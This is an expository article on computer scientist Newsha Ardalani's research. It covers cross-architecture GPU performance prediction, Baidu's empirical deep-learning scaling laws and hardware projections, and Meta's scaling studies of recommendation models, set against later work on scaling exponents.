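# Newsha Ardalani's work on scaling laws and data-centric benchmarks

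## Newsha Ardalani's career and the basics of learning curves

Newsha Ardalani is a computer scientist who trained in computer architecture, the design of processors and the systems around them, and now works on the data side of machine learning. Much of her published work, most of it joint, concerns how much a model improves when an engineer trains it on more data, such as twice as much. Practitioners had long believed that more data helps. Ardalani and her co-authors at the Chinese search company Baidu helped measure how much it helps, and the relation is regular enough that a team can estimate the gain from a larger dataset before paying to collect it and train on it.

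Ardalani received her doctorate from the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2016, under the computer architect Karthikeyan Sankaralingam. By the following year she was at Baidu's research arm. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) lists all nine authors at Baidu Research, with Ardalani third. She already knew the first author, Joel Hestness. In her dissertation, *Cross-Architecture Performance Prediction Using Machine Learning* (Ardalani, 2016), she names him among the architecture students she had learned from. She returned to her doctoral subject in June 2019 with *A Static Analysis-based Cross-Architecture Performance Prediction Using Machine Learning* (Ardalani, Thakker and colleagues, 2019). The listing for that paper still names Baidu Research, presumably because of her.

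By 2022 she was at Meta, where she co-wrote a study of scaling in recommendation models. An undated biography on the page of the *DataPerf Working Group* describes her as a research scientist at Meta's research laboratory, Facebook AI Research (FAIR). The group is part of MLCommons, a non-profit association that maintains machine-learning benchmarks, and the page lists Ardalani and Praveen Paritosh of Google as chairs. According to the biography, she works on data scalability, data perishability (how quickly data loses its usefulness with age) and data valuation (what a piece of data is worth to a model), and on their consequences for the design of large AI systems. Meta is still her most recent known employer. *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives a Meta address for her.

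### Predicting GPU speed from CPU code

Her doctoral work dealt with predicting how much faster a program would run on a graphics processing unit (GPU) than on an ordinary processor (CPU). A GPU carries out thousands of small operations at once and can be far faster, but only on programs that suit it. Rewriting a program for a GPU takes skilled labour, and the programmer often learns whether it was worthwhile only after doing it. *Cross-Architecture Performance Prediction (XAPP) Using CPU Code to Predict GPU Performance* (2015) describes a tool that estimates the speed-up from the CPU version alone. Ardalani wrote the paper with Clint Lestourgeon, Sankaralingam and Xiaojin Zhu; all four were at Wisconsin.

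XAPP is based on the observation that running time on a given GPU is a function of the program's own properties, such as the share of its operations that access memory or the regularity of its branching, with the hardware's characteristics as constants. For programs that existed in both CPU and GPU versions, Ardalani and her co-authors measured these properties while the CPU version ran and paired them with the GPU version's running time. They gathered 42 such pieces of code, known as kernels, and derived 80 more by changing inputs or code, for a total of 122 data points. XAPP fits 100 regression models, each to a different random resampling of the training examples. For a new program, it sorts the 100 predictions and averages the 60 around the median. It discards the rest because single models are erratic. For one kernel with a true speed-up of 10, their predictions ranged from 1 to 40.

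Ardalani and colleagues tested XAPP 100 times, each time drawing ten kernels at random from a pool of 24 that had no modified copies in the training data and training on everything else. The average error was 26.9% on one GPU and 36.0% on a second GPU of a different design. True speed-ups in the pool ranged from 0.8 (the GPU was slower) to 109, so estimates with errors of that size are still useful for deciding whether to port a kernel, and XAPP placed all the kernels that were not worth porting in the right range. However, most of the 100 test sets contained at least one kernel with an error above 50%, and XAPP predicted a speed-up of 15.6 for a kernel whose true speed-up was 34.4. The tool also needs new timings for every GPU model, and it could not account for two specialised kinds of GPU memory because only five of the original kernels used them. The researchers warned users not to treat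 it as a black box.

In the dissertation, Ardalani added a version that extracts the properties from the source code without running it. The abstract reports a 27% error for the exact speed-up and 98% accuracy for the speed-up range, across more than 120 kernels. In both this work and the later work on data, researchers fit a formula to measurements they can readily make, then use it to estimate the result of a trial they would rather not run. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the new case resembles the old ones.

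### Loss and the learning curve

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and its size is the number of parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to fit a set of examples called the training data. To check whether the model has learned anything general, researchers compute its loss on test data, which are examples they kept out of training. The loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are, so lower is better.

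For a model that sorts images into classes, the loss can be the share of test images it gets wrong. For a model that predicts the next word, the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, averaged over all the words. A probability of 0.1 for the right word gives a loss of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.2 gives about 1.6.

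A learning curve plots error on unseen data against the size of the training set. Each point on it comes from a separate training run on a different amount of data. (Engineers also plot how one model improves over the course of a single run, which is another matter.) Across a wide range of sizes, learning curves follow a power law:

error = α·m^β

Here m is the number of training examples, α is a positive constant and the exponent β is negative. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log(error) = log α + β·log m, which is a straight line on log-log axes with slope β and a height set by α.

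The simplest case is estimating a coin's chance of heads by counting heads in m tosses. The average error shrinks as m^−0.5, so four times as many tosses halve it. Hestness and colleagues prove this for a fair coin. Theoretical work had mostly led researchers to expect exponents of −0.5 or −1 for learning machines as well. In real neural networks, the Baidu team usually found exponents between −0.07 and −0.35, which means much slower improvement.

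A pure power law heads towards zero error, and few real tasks permit that. The fuller version adds a constant:

error = α·m^β + γ

As m grows, the first term shrinks toward zero, leaving γ. A curve can level off because the model is too small to absorb more data, in which case a larger model will lower γ. It can also level off because it has reached the irreducible error, which no amount of data, model size or computation will remove. Irreducible error includes the effect of wrong labels in the data and the uncertainty of the task itself, since the same input may have more than one correct answer. Telling these cases apart is hard in practice. Hestness and colleagues suggest comparing the model with people who have the same information. If the people do better, the model probably has room to improve.

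A full learning curve has three regions. In the first, the model has so little data that it can do no better than guess. In the Baidu team's image experiments, guessing among 1,000 classes gave an error rate of about 99.9%, and models stayed near that rate until they had roughly 25 images per class. The second is the power-law region, where added data lowers the error at a steady rate on the log-log plot. In the third, the curve flattens as it approaches the irreducible error. The evidence for this last region is thinner than for the other two, because none of the real applications in the study reached it and the team had confirmed the floor only on toy problems.

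### What doubling the data buys

Under a pure power law, multiplying the dataset by k multiplies the error by k^β, whatever the value of the constant α. Doubling the data therefore multiplies the error by 2^β, and halving the error requires k = 2^(−1/β) times as much data. With the measured exponent of −0.309 for classifying images, that is about 9.4 times as much data. With the measured exponent of −0.066 for predicting words, it is about 36,000 times as much.

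| Task | Exponent β | Fall in error when data doubles | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 4.5% | about 36,000 times as much |
| Classifying images | −0.309 | 19% | about 9 times as much |
| Estimating a coin's bias | −0.5 | 29% | 4 times as much |

The figure of 36,000 is somewhat doubtful. The exponent sits in the denominator, so small changes in it have large effects. Another network design on the same word task had an exponent of −0.070, which lowers the figure to about 20,000. The figure is also a long extrapolation. The word models trained on between 0.1% and 40% of a billion-word dataset, and over that 400-fold range an exponent of −0.066 implies that the loss falls by about a third, so the team never observed a halving. For images, the power-law region ran from about 25 to 800 images per class, a 32-fold range, so the ninefold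 increase lies within what the team measured.

The two tasks also use different losses, cross-entropy for words and the share of wrong answers for images, so halving one is not equivalent to halving the other. But the different losses do not explain the gap. Measured by cross-entropy, the image models had an exponent of −0.350, so halving their loss would take about seven times the data.

A constant γ further increases the data needed to reduce error. Suppose an image model has a total error of 15%, of which 5 points are irreducible, so no amount of data would bring the error below 5%. Halving the total to 7.5% means cutting the other 10 points to 2.5, a factor of four. At an exponent of −0.309, that takes about 89 times the data, compared with about nine times under a pure power law.

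### Data-centric work and Ardalani's stated views

These calculations treat every example as equally useful. In much of her later work, Ardalani studies what happens when examples differ in quality. In data-centric work, researchers hold the model fixed and try to improve the data, for instance by selecting better examples or correcting labels. According to MLCommons, machine-learning researchers have mostly done the reverse, taking the largest existing dataset as given and concentrating on the model.

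*DataPerf*, by Mazumder, Banbury and colleagues, presents a benchmark suite for scoring datasets, and Ardalani is one of its more than forty authors. She also helped to organise the *DataPerf* workshop in July 2022 (Aroyo, Ardalani and colleagues) and its 2023 successor, the *DMLR Workshop* (Zhang, Paritosh and colleagues). At the 2023 workshop she had a poster with Mostafa Elhoushi and Carole-Jean Wu, subtitled "Bad Data Slows Training".

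Her public statements are technical, and she appears to have published no views on AI risk, timelines or governance. The closest she comes to a general outlook is the discussion in the 2017 paper, which she wrote with eight co-authors. Hestness and colleagues considered larger datasets and more computation a lower-risk way to improve accuracy than searching for new model designs, which they thought often depends on "unreliable epiphany". They had found nothing that changed the exponent, but they thought a better one could bring immense gains, especially in language modelling. A model would have to learn more from each additional example. They suspected that this might require changing the data, so they recommended studying methods such as filtering and augmentation (making altered copies of existing examples). The 2026 paper by Ardalani and colleagues examines how changes in text quality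 affect scaling laws for language models.

The Baidu team also expected learning curves to save effort. If a better design lowers the error by the same proportion at every dataset size, researchers can compare designs on small datasets and scale up only the best one. The team cautioned that the small dataset must already be large enough to lie in the power-law region. They left how to determine this in advance to future work, and they had seen badly tuned models do no better than guessing on datasets that were large enough for other models.

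Some of their advice was for hardware designers. Lower-precision arithmetic makes a chip faster but reduces the model's accuracy, by up to 20% in the paper's example. If the extra speed lets a team train a larger model on more data, the team may recover that accuracy, and it can use a fitted learning curve to estimate whether it will. Designers can evaluate a proposed hardware feature the same way before anyone builds the chip, by estimating the gain in speed and then the gain in accuracy it would allow.

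## Training experiments at Baidu and the projections drawn from them

Hestness and colleagues used about 50 years of GPU time on the training runs behind their fitted learning curves, and single runs lasted up to six weeks. The runs covered translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Two years later, Ardalani and two of her co-authors worked backwards from the same curves to estimate how much data and hardware models would need to reach accuracies that none had yet reached.

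### How the team measured a curve

For each task, the team took a model design with state-of-the-art accuracy and reproduced its published result. They then shuffled the dataset and split it into subsets that roughly doubled in size, such as 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% of the whole. Shuffling makes a small subset resemble the full dataset, so a change in error reflects the amount of data rather than its content.

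Finding the best model for each subset took the most computation. On the smallest subset, the team trained many versions of the design, varying the number of layers and their width, and kept the one with the lowest error. For the next subset, they scaled that version up, trained a new group of candidates around the larger size and again kept the best. In most cases they also tuned the training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. They scored every model on a single validation set that shared no examples with any subset. They then plotted the lowest error at each data size on log-log axes and fitted a straight line.

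The translation results show why it matters to search for the best model at each data size. Two models of fixed size, with 17 million and 48 million parameters, improved with exponents of −0.360 and −0.300 as the data grew, then levelled off. Across the best models at each data size, the exponent was only −0.128. The steeper exponents describe how fast one model approaches its own limit, so a team that enlarges its model as its data grows should plan with the shallower one.

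| Task | Type of model | Error exponent | Best model size grows as data to the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, German to English | LSTM with attention | −0.128 | not reported |
| Next word | LSTM; recurrent highway network | −0.066; −0.070 | 0.69 to 0.78 |
| Next character | Recurrent highway network | −0.094 | 0.78 to 0.92 |
| Images (top guess wrong) | ResNet | −0.309 | 0.57 |
| Speech (wrong characters) | Deep Speech 2; attention model | −0.299; −0.296 | not reported |

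The LSTM (long short-term memory network) and the recurrent highway network are recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a memory of earlier items. A ResNet is a deep image network with connections that skip layers.

The exponent closest to the −0.5 of earlier theory was −0.488, which the team found for image models when it counted an answer as right if the correct class was among the model's five best guesses. Counting only the single best guess gave −0.309 with the same networks and images. An exponent therefore depends on how researchers score errors as well as on the task.

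Model size grew more slowly than the amount of data, with exponents of 0.57 to 0.92, so doubling the data requires a model about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large.

The curves are less reliable for the largest datasets than in the middle of the range. The team ran out of GPU memory there, and their biggest language models at first had higher error than the power law predicted. They attributed this to poor tuning, and larger batches and learning rates closed much of the gap. But tuning harder whenever a result misses the prediction makes it difficult to find evidence against a power law.

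### Whether architecture changes the exponent

In the 2017 paper, the team claimed that a better architecture (the design of the network) lowers the whole curve by a constant proportion without changing its slope. In word prediction, four-layer LSTMs did about 1.5% worse than two-layer ones at every data size. In character prediction, the team changed the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters during training) from plain stochastic gradient descent to Adam, which cut the loss by about 5% but barely changed the exponent, from −0.0936 to −0.0954. The two speech architectures also had nearly equal exponents.

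This is narrow evidence for a general claim. The language and speech comparisons were all between recurrent networks, and the image tests used only ResNets. None included a Transformer, the architecture behind most later language models, which processes a whole passage at once and lets each word draw directly on the words before it. The team wrote in the discussion that architecture improvements "might not improve" the exponent, but in the conclusion that they do not. The tests could also easily miss a small difference. Over the 400-fold range of the word experiments, exponents of −0.066 and −0.070 give losses only about 2.4% apart.

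Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, studied scaling in Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on up to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). At a fixed parameter count, the network's depth and width hardly affected the loss, which is consistent with the Baidu claim within one family of models. Their LSTMs matched Transformers on tokens early in a passage but did worse on later ones. They compared the two by model size, however, so they did not test whether the data exponents differ. Their Transformer exponent for data, −0.095 in the sign convention used here, is steeper than Baidu's −0.066. But the two studies used different text and different units of text, so the gap may have nothing to do with architecture.

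Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of roughly 2 to 30 million parameters on the same web text and plotted loss against computation, the number of arithmetic operations in training. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they found exponents of −0.067 for the LSTM and −0.093 for the Transformer, with a fitting uncertainty of about 0.001. The LSTM exponent matches Baidu's word exponent by coincidence, since Baidu's describes scaling with data rather than computation.

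When architectures have different scaling exponents, the better one's lead grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the irreducible level, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. This weakens the Baidu team's advice to compare architectures on small datasets and scale up the winner. A small test would have shown the Transformer ahead but greatly understated its lead, and a design that starts behind but improves faster could lose such a test.

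Other results from the same experiments support Baidu's findings. Gundlach and colleagues built a second Transformer with four components returned to roughly their 2017 form, and its exponent was −0.089, close to the modern version's. Changing the optimiser also made little difference to the slope. Depth is a partial exception. An LSTM with two layers had a shallower slope than one with a single layer, whereas the Baidu team saw no such effect between two layers and four.

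Gundlach and colleagues have good evidence that LSTMs and Transformers scale with different exponents, but the LSTM's exponent is less certain. They found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and they acknowledge that a more exhaustive search for training settings might improve the exponent. Their extrapolations to large scale are also rough. They estimate that better algorithms made training 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, mostly because of the move to Transformers. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, that figure would be 485 or about 36,000, even with the curves fixed to pass through a measured point.

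The result also applies only to the classic LSTM, not to recurrence in general. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), a modernised LSTM reaches a lower training loss than a Transformer for the same computation. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that a model combining Transformer and recurrent layers learns more efficiently from data. Its developers attributed the gain to the coefficient, the constant that sets the height of the curve. They held the exponents equal across architectures, so the comparison cannot show whether the slopes differ.

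Researchers still disagree about whether design can change the scaling exponents of Transformers. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, make an argument close to the 2017 claim, that general mechanisms fix the exponents of current language models and that only the coefficients respond to design and data. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, report that design can change the exponents too. Their largest effects came from making a Transformer grow during training, for example by running the same layers through more and more loops. One such model, with 7.4 billion parameters, matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks using about a twentieth of the computation. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so other advances may account for part of the difference. A modest change to an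 ordinary Transformer, feeding the normalised output of an earlier block back in, also steepened the curve, though by less. This result is harder to reconcile with Liu and Gore's argument.

The 2017 claim therefore looks wrong as a general rule, though it still describes most routine changes to a model. Later work gives more support to the team's other suspicion, that the exponent comes mainly from the structure of the problem and its data. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes the same pattern in later measurements and notes that theory explains it only in part. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), researchers trained models on progressively simpler artificial text and saw the exponents change steadily. The Baidu team had also called for a theory that would predict exponents, and *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026)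 offers one for language. It uses statistical properties of the text to predict a data exponent between −0.172 and −0.198 for a collection of simple children's stories and between −0.116 and −0.166 for Wikipedia articles. Both ranges overlap with those fitted to trained models.

### Why the advice on model size differs

Later papers seem to contradict Baidu on how large a model should be for its data, in large part because the teams held different things fixed. The Baidu team asked which model does best on a given dataset, with no limit on computation. Kaplan and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more data. They concluded that most of it should go to the model, and that training should stop well before the loss levels off. With ten times the computation, they would make the model about five times as large and use only twice the data. They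 also had a separate rule for how much data a model needs to avoid overfitting, which means fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revisited the fixed-budget question in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model they built. They concluded from more than 400 training runs that model size and data should grow in equal proportion.

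| Work | Question | Data growth when model size doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, word models | Which model size is best for this dataset? | about 2.7 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues, overfitting rule | How much data does this model need to avoid overfitting? | about 1.7 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues, fixed budget | How should a team divide its computation? | about 1.3 times |
| *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* | How should a team divide its computation? | 2 times |

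Only the last two rows directly contradict each other, and the Chinchilla answer has held up. The 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla used the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, but trained on four times the data and did better on a wide range of tasks. Gundlach and colleagues say the 2020 advice was wrong because the experiments behind it used small models, left the embedding tables out of the parameter count, and started every run with a warm-up of the same length. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to extrapolation from the early part of training.

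The Chinchilla rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found the original parameter counts ambiguous by up to 15.2%, refitted the law under three interpretations of those counts, and got about 20 each time. The rule minimises loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers who care about that cost train smaller models on far more data.

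### Who found scaling laws first

The Baidu team cited earlier work on power-law learning curves, including a 1992 theoretical study by Shun-ichi Amari and colleagues. They also cited a 2001 study in which Michele Banko and Eric Brill used up to a billion words of text to train programs to choose between easily confused words. The programs' errors appear to follow a power law. The team claimed only to be the first, as far as they knew, to measure such curves across a broad range of applications and models.

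Later researchers divide the credit differently. Schaeffer and colleagues say the 2017 paper and then Kaplan's laid the foundation. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, start their list of scaling-law research with a 1994 paper by Corinna Cortes and colleagues, and they credit Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues in 2019 with the first formula to combine model size and data size. Kaplan and colleagues described the two Baidu papers, both of which Ardalani co-wrote, as perhaps the closest to their own work. The idea of a power law predates Baidu's work, which contributed the breadth of the early measurements.

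### From target accuracy to data and hardware

Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, solved the power law for the amount of data, starting from a target error:

growth in data = (target error / current error)^(1/β)

For word models, the best loss at the time was 3.37 and the target was 2.48. With an exponent of −0.066, the formula gives (2.48/3.37)^(−15.2), so reaching the target would take about 100 times as much data. The best model size grew as data to the power 0.68, and 100^0.68 is about 23, so the projection was a model of 23.8 billion parameters trained on 77 billion words.

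They did the same for the other tasks, with targets based on what experts wanted and on published estimates of irreducible error. To estimate training time, they measured the arithmetic and memory traffic of real training steps and scaled both up. The times below are best cases for one pass over the data on a single hypothetical accelerator (a processor for machine learning), similar to a leading NVIDIA GPU of the time but with unlimited memory.

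| Task | Current error | Target | Data growth | Model growth | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | 3.37 | 2.48 | 100 times | 23 times | 84 years |
| Next character | 1.30 bits | 0.70 bits | 971 times | 456 times | about 9,600 years |
| Translation | 28% | 12% | 750 times | 90 times | about 44 years |
| Speech | 9.5% | 4% | 33 times | 6.6 times | 93 days |
| Images | 19.4% | 5% | 81 times | 12 times | 84 days |

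The speech figure does not follow from the published exponent, which gives about 20 times the data. The word figure is sensitive to the exponent and falls from about 100 to 80 at −0.070, the value for the recurrent highway network. It is also an extrapolation to roughly 250 times the largest sample on which the Baidu team had trained a word model.

A more serious problem is that the formula has no term for irreducible error, although the authors chose a per-word target close to estimates of the lowest possible loss for English. Kaplan's team later made a rough guess that the lowest possible loss on their web text was 1.7 per token, which is about 2.4 per word at their 1.4 tokens per word. That is just under the 2.48 target. The texts differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the last part of the improvement could take far more data than projected.

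The authors worked out on paper how to reduce the 84 years to about a week. They first switched to a variant of the LSTM that does less arithmetic in its last stages, which cut the best case to 2,707 days. Next they considered data parallelism, in which many copies of the model process different examples at the same time and then pool their updates. With 1,024 accelerators, a pass would take 6.2 days, but each accelerator would need about 126 gigabytes of memory and had only 32. They settled on 512 copies and spread the layers of each copy over four accelerators, 2,048 in all. One layer, the embedding table, was still too big for a single accelerator, so they divided it among three. A pass would then take 7.2 days, and the accelerators would achieve 14.5% of their peak arithmetic rate.

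They concluded from this that language models would need accelerators with much more memory and larger on-chip caches, while chip designers were mostly pursuing faster arithmetic. They also urged hardware makers to pay more attention to recurrent networks.

### How the forecast compares with later models

The 2019 forecast of model size held up. The authors expected models to reach hundreds of billions of parameters, and by 2022 GPT-3 had 175 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion. Training data grew well past the projected 77 billion words. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about a trillion words at Kaplan's ratio of tokens to words. The warning about memory was also sound. At four bytes each, GPT-3's parameters alone fill 700 gigabytes, more than twenty times the memory capacity of the accelerator in the 2019 plan.

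These sizes do not confirm the learning curve behind the forecast, because developers had other reasons to build very large models, including Kaplan's advice. According to the Chinchilla analysis, GPT-3 and Gopher were too large for the data they trained on. Later results also do not show directly whether the word target was reachable at the projected scale, because later teams measured loss on different text and in different units.

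The forecast was wrong about the type of network, since GPT-3, Gopher, Megatron-Turing NLG and Chinchilla are all Transformers. The case for more memory still holds because it depends mainly on the number of parameters, but the advice to design hardware around recurrent networks does not. Recurrent layers have since returned in designs such as xLSTM and Olmo Hybrid, in forms quite different from the LSTMs that the Baidu researchers measured.

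## Measurements on a recommendation model at Meta

The Baidu curves covered language, image and speech models, but not the recommendation models that internet companies use to rank posts and advertisements. *Understanding Scaling Laws for Recommendation Models* (Ardalani, Wu and colleagues, 2022) measured how the loss of one of Meta's production models changed with data, parameters and computation. Adding parameters no longer lowered the loss much, but adding data still did.

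### How a click-prediction model works

A click-prediction model estimates the probability that a user will click on an item, such as an advertisement. The study's model resembles Meta's open-source Deep Learning Recommendation Model (DLRM). Some of its inputs are numbers, such as the user's age or the time of day. Others are categories, such as the web pages the user has recently viewed, and must be converted into numbers before the network can use them.

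The model therefore keeps embedding tables. Each row is a list of learned numbers that represents one category, and the model looks up the rows that apply to the user and the item. Dense layers, in which every input affects every output, turn the numerical inputs into a similar list. An interaction layer then combines the lists in pairs, so the model can learn, for example, that a certain kind of advertisement does well with users of a certain age. A top network, which Meta's engineers call the overarch, computes the probability from the results.

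Embedding tables hold more than 90% of the parameters. A table with a million rows of 64 numbers has 64 million parameters, whereas a dense layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs has about one million. But the tables need little arithmetic, because each prediction reads only a few rows. Adding rows makes the model larger without adding computation, so the size of a recommendation model is a poor guide to how much computation its training needs.

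### The experiments and the fitted curves

Ardalani and her co-authors trained models on random subsets of Meta's production data, doubling the size each time from 5 million to 5.12 billion examples, with one pass over the data for each model. They chose the sizes so that a run took less than a day on 8 to 16 GPUs. They also varied the model's size in four ways.

| Change to the model | Range tested |
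|---|---|
| More rows in the embedding tables | 1/64 to 8 times the original |
| Wider embeddings (more numbers per row) | 4 to 1,024 numbers |
| Wider layers in the top network | 1/256 to 32 times the original |
| All dense layers wider | 1/8 to 8 times the original |

They measured loss as normalised entropy, which is the model's cross-entropy divided by the cross-entropy of always predicting the average click rate. A value of 1 means the model does no better than that constant prediction. For the published curves, they also divided each value by the lowest one from any of their experiments, so their best run scores 1 on the final scale.

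They fitted each curve with a power law plus a constant:

L(x) = αx^(−β) + γ

Here x is the number of examples, parameters or arithmetic operations, and γ is again the floor. The formula now includes the minus sign, so β is positive.

| Resource | β | γ | R² (1 is a perfect fit) | Saturated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.97 to 0.98 | 0.999 | No |
| Computation | 0.12 to 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.999 | No |
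| Parameters | 0.4 to 7.6 | 0.97 to 1 | 0.9 | Yes |

With the dataset fixed, adding parameters to models of production size made almost no difference, whichever part of the model grew. The exponents for parameters were large, but a power law with a large exponent drops quickly and then becomes almost flat, and these models were already on the flat part. Ardalani and colleagues concluded that industry-scale models were overfitting. For embeddings, the returns began to diminish at a width of about 64 numbers, however many rows the tables had.

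At β = 0.1, ten times the data cuts the reducible part of the loss, αx^(−β), by about a fifth, since 10^(−0.1) is 0.79. Halving the reducible part takes 1,024 times the data, which is also the ratio between the largest and smallest datasets in the study.

On the study's scale, a γ of 0.98 means that unlimited resources would lower the loss to only about 2% below that of the best run. Ten times the data would remove a fifth of that 2%, or 0.4% of the total loss. This scale differs from plain normalised entropy, where 0.98 would describe a model barely better than guessing the average click rate.

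That leaves this design little room to improve in absolute terms, but small changes are worth a lot of money in advertising. Two later Meta teams count a reduction of 0.02% as significant, so 0.4% would be twenty times their threshold. The floor is also uncertain, because the curves for data and computation had not yet flattened and the team had to extrapolate it. If γ is 0.97 instead of 0.98, the remaining room is 3%, not 2%.

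### Advice on data and hardware

The paper's main recommendation is to favour data over parameters "until a higher-performing model architecture emerges". Facebook had done the reverse between 2019 and 2021, when its recommendation models grew 20-fold in parameters and their training sets only 2.4-fold. Ardalani and her co-authors cite two earlier papers for this growth, including *Sustainable AI* (2021), a paper on the environmental implications of AI that Ardalani wrote with Carole-Jean Wu and others.

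Hardware designers usually work three to five years ahead, so they need to forecast how models will grow. The 2022 paper recommends that they stop planning for larger recommendation models and build systems that can train on larger datasets. The 2019 projections showed a need for accelerators with much more memory, but they were for language models, where extra parameters still helped.

The authors qualified their advice by noting that limits on data retention prevent a company from adding raw data indefinitely. They proposed three remedies. A company could log more of what happens, especially the items users did not click on. It could use models trained on old data as teachers for new ones, to preserve some of what was learned from that data. Or it could record more features of each example instead of more examples. The authors also mentioned discarding less useful examples as a way to improve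 on the power law.

Ardalani and her coauthors expected better architectures to bring only short-term gains. They based this on the 2017 claim that architecture does not change the scaling exponent. Later experiments on language models have weakened that claim.

### How far the result extends

The study covers one architecture and uses private data, so outsiders cannot repeat it. The R² values show how well the curves fit the runs they were fitted to, which is a weaker test than predicting the loss of a larger run. All four changes to the model altered the number of rows or the width of a component. None added layers or enlarged the tables and the dense layers together, so part of the saturation may have come from whatever the team held fixed.

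Other teams at Meta have since confirmed the plateau for designs of this type. *Wukong* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) used the DLRM from the 2022 study as a baseline and scaled it further by enlarging its top network. The internal dataset had 146 billion examples, about 28 times as many as the largest set in the earlier study. The model stopped improving beyond 31 billion operations per example. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) found that Meta's older recommendation models levelled off at about 200 billion parameters.

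### Whether a better architecture has emerged

Both 2024 teams also built designs that kept improving where the older ones stopped. Zhang and colleagues fixed the embedding tables of their model, Wukong, at 627 billion parameters and enlarged only the part that combines features. Wukong stacks layers that combine features in pairs, as DLRM does, so the first layer captures combinations of up to two features, the second up to four and the third up to eight. Its loss fell by about 0.1% each time the computation per example quadrupled, even beyond 100 billion operations. Adding layers, which the 2022 study had not tried, was among the most effective changes.

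Zhai and colleagues changed the task with generative recommenders, which treat a user's history as a sequence of actions, much as a language model treats text. These models reached 1.5 trillion parameters and improved steadily over a thousandfold range of training computation. Zhai and colleagues call the relation a power law, but the lines they plot are straight in the logarithm of computation. Each tenfold increase in computation lowers the ranking loss by about 0.012, or roughly 2.5%.

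In an online test, the generative ranking model raised the main engagement measure by 12.4%. Its offline loss was 2.7% lower than the production model's on one task and 2.5% lower on another. Under the 2022 formula, unlimited resources could improve the old design by at most 2 to 3%. The comparison is loose because the tasks and data differ, but the new design seems to have gained about as much as unlimited scaling of the old one would have. With little computation, however, the older models sometimes did better because engineers had refined their input features by hand over many years.

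Some of the evidence comes from outside Meta. In *FuXi-α*, a study by Huawei and the University of Science and Technology of China, Ye, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a sequence model on about a billion interactions from a music app. The model kept improving as they added layers, until they ran out of memory at 32. In a week-long test on Huawei Music, listening time per user rose by 5.10%. The number of songs played rose by 4.76% according to the abstract, or 4.67% according to the results section.

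The researchers released their code and also tested the model on public data, where the gains from size were less regular. On a set of one million film ratings, the model did worse with 16 layers than with 8, which they attributed to the small amount of data. On a video dataset about seven times as large, it was still improving at 16 layers. Using more negative examples in training helped more than adding layers. This partly supports the 2022 paper's proposal to log more negatives, although Ye and colleagues drew theirs at random.

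A new architecture may not be necessary everywhere. In *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied models at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that shortlist advertisements before the final ranking. Both plain dense networks and Transformers followed a predictable curve as computation grew. But the fitted curve usually has six bends and 21 adjustable constants, so a close fit is weak evidence of how the models would behave at larger scales.

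### Ads ranking at Meta in 2026

Meta's August 2026 post *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* reported that the newest sequence model in GEM, Meta's ads model, improves log-linearly with computation and shows "no signs of saturation". According to Meta (2025), GEM's architecture is four times as efficient as the original ranking models at improving ad performance with a given amount of data and computation. The August post also reported that conversions (such as purchases) have risen by a cumulative 6% on Instagram. On Facebook, conversions have risen by 3% and ad clicks by 3.5%. These gains include the effects of other improvements to the models, so they do not measure the benefit of scale alone.

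*LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the post, describes a system that splits the work between two models. A large user model runs in the background and compresses thousands of past events into a stored summary. A small ranking model uses this summary to score advertisements within milliseconds. About half of any improvement in the large model carried over to the small one. Together, the two models reduced the loss of Meta's main ads ranker by 0.25% and raised conversions on Facebook Feed and Reels by 4.3%.

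Their experiments also show that holding one part of a model fixed can limit the gains from enlarging another. With eight layers, a network 128 numbers wide reduced the loss by 0.10%, and one 256 wide reduced it by 0.17%. A two-layer network 1,024 wide used more computation than either but reduced the loss by only 0.08%, so a team that had tested width alone would have concluded that size has little effect.

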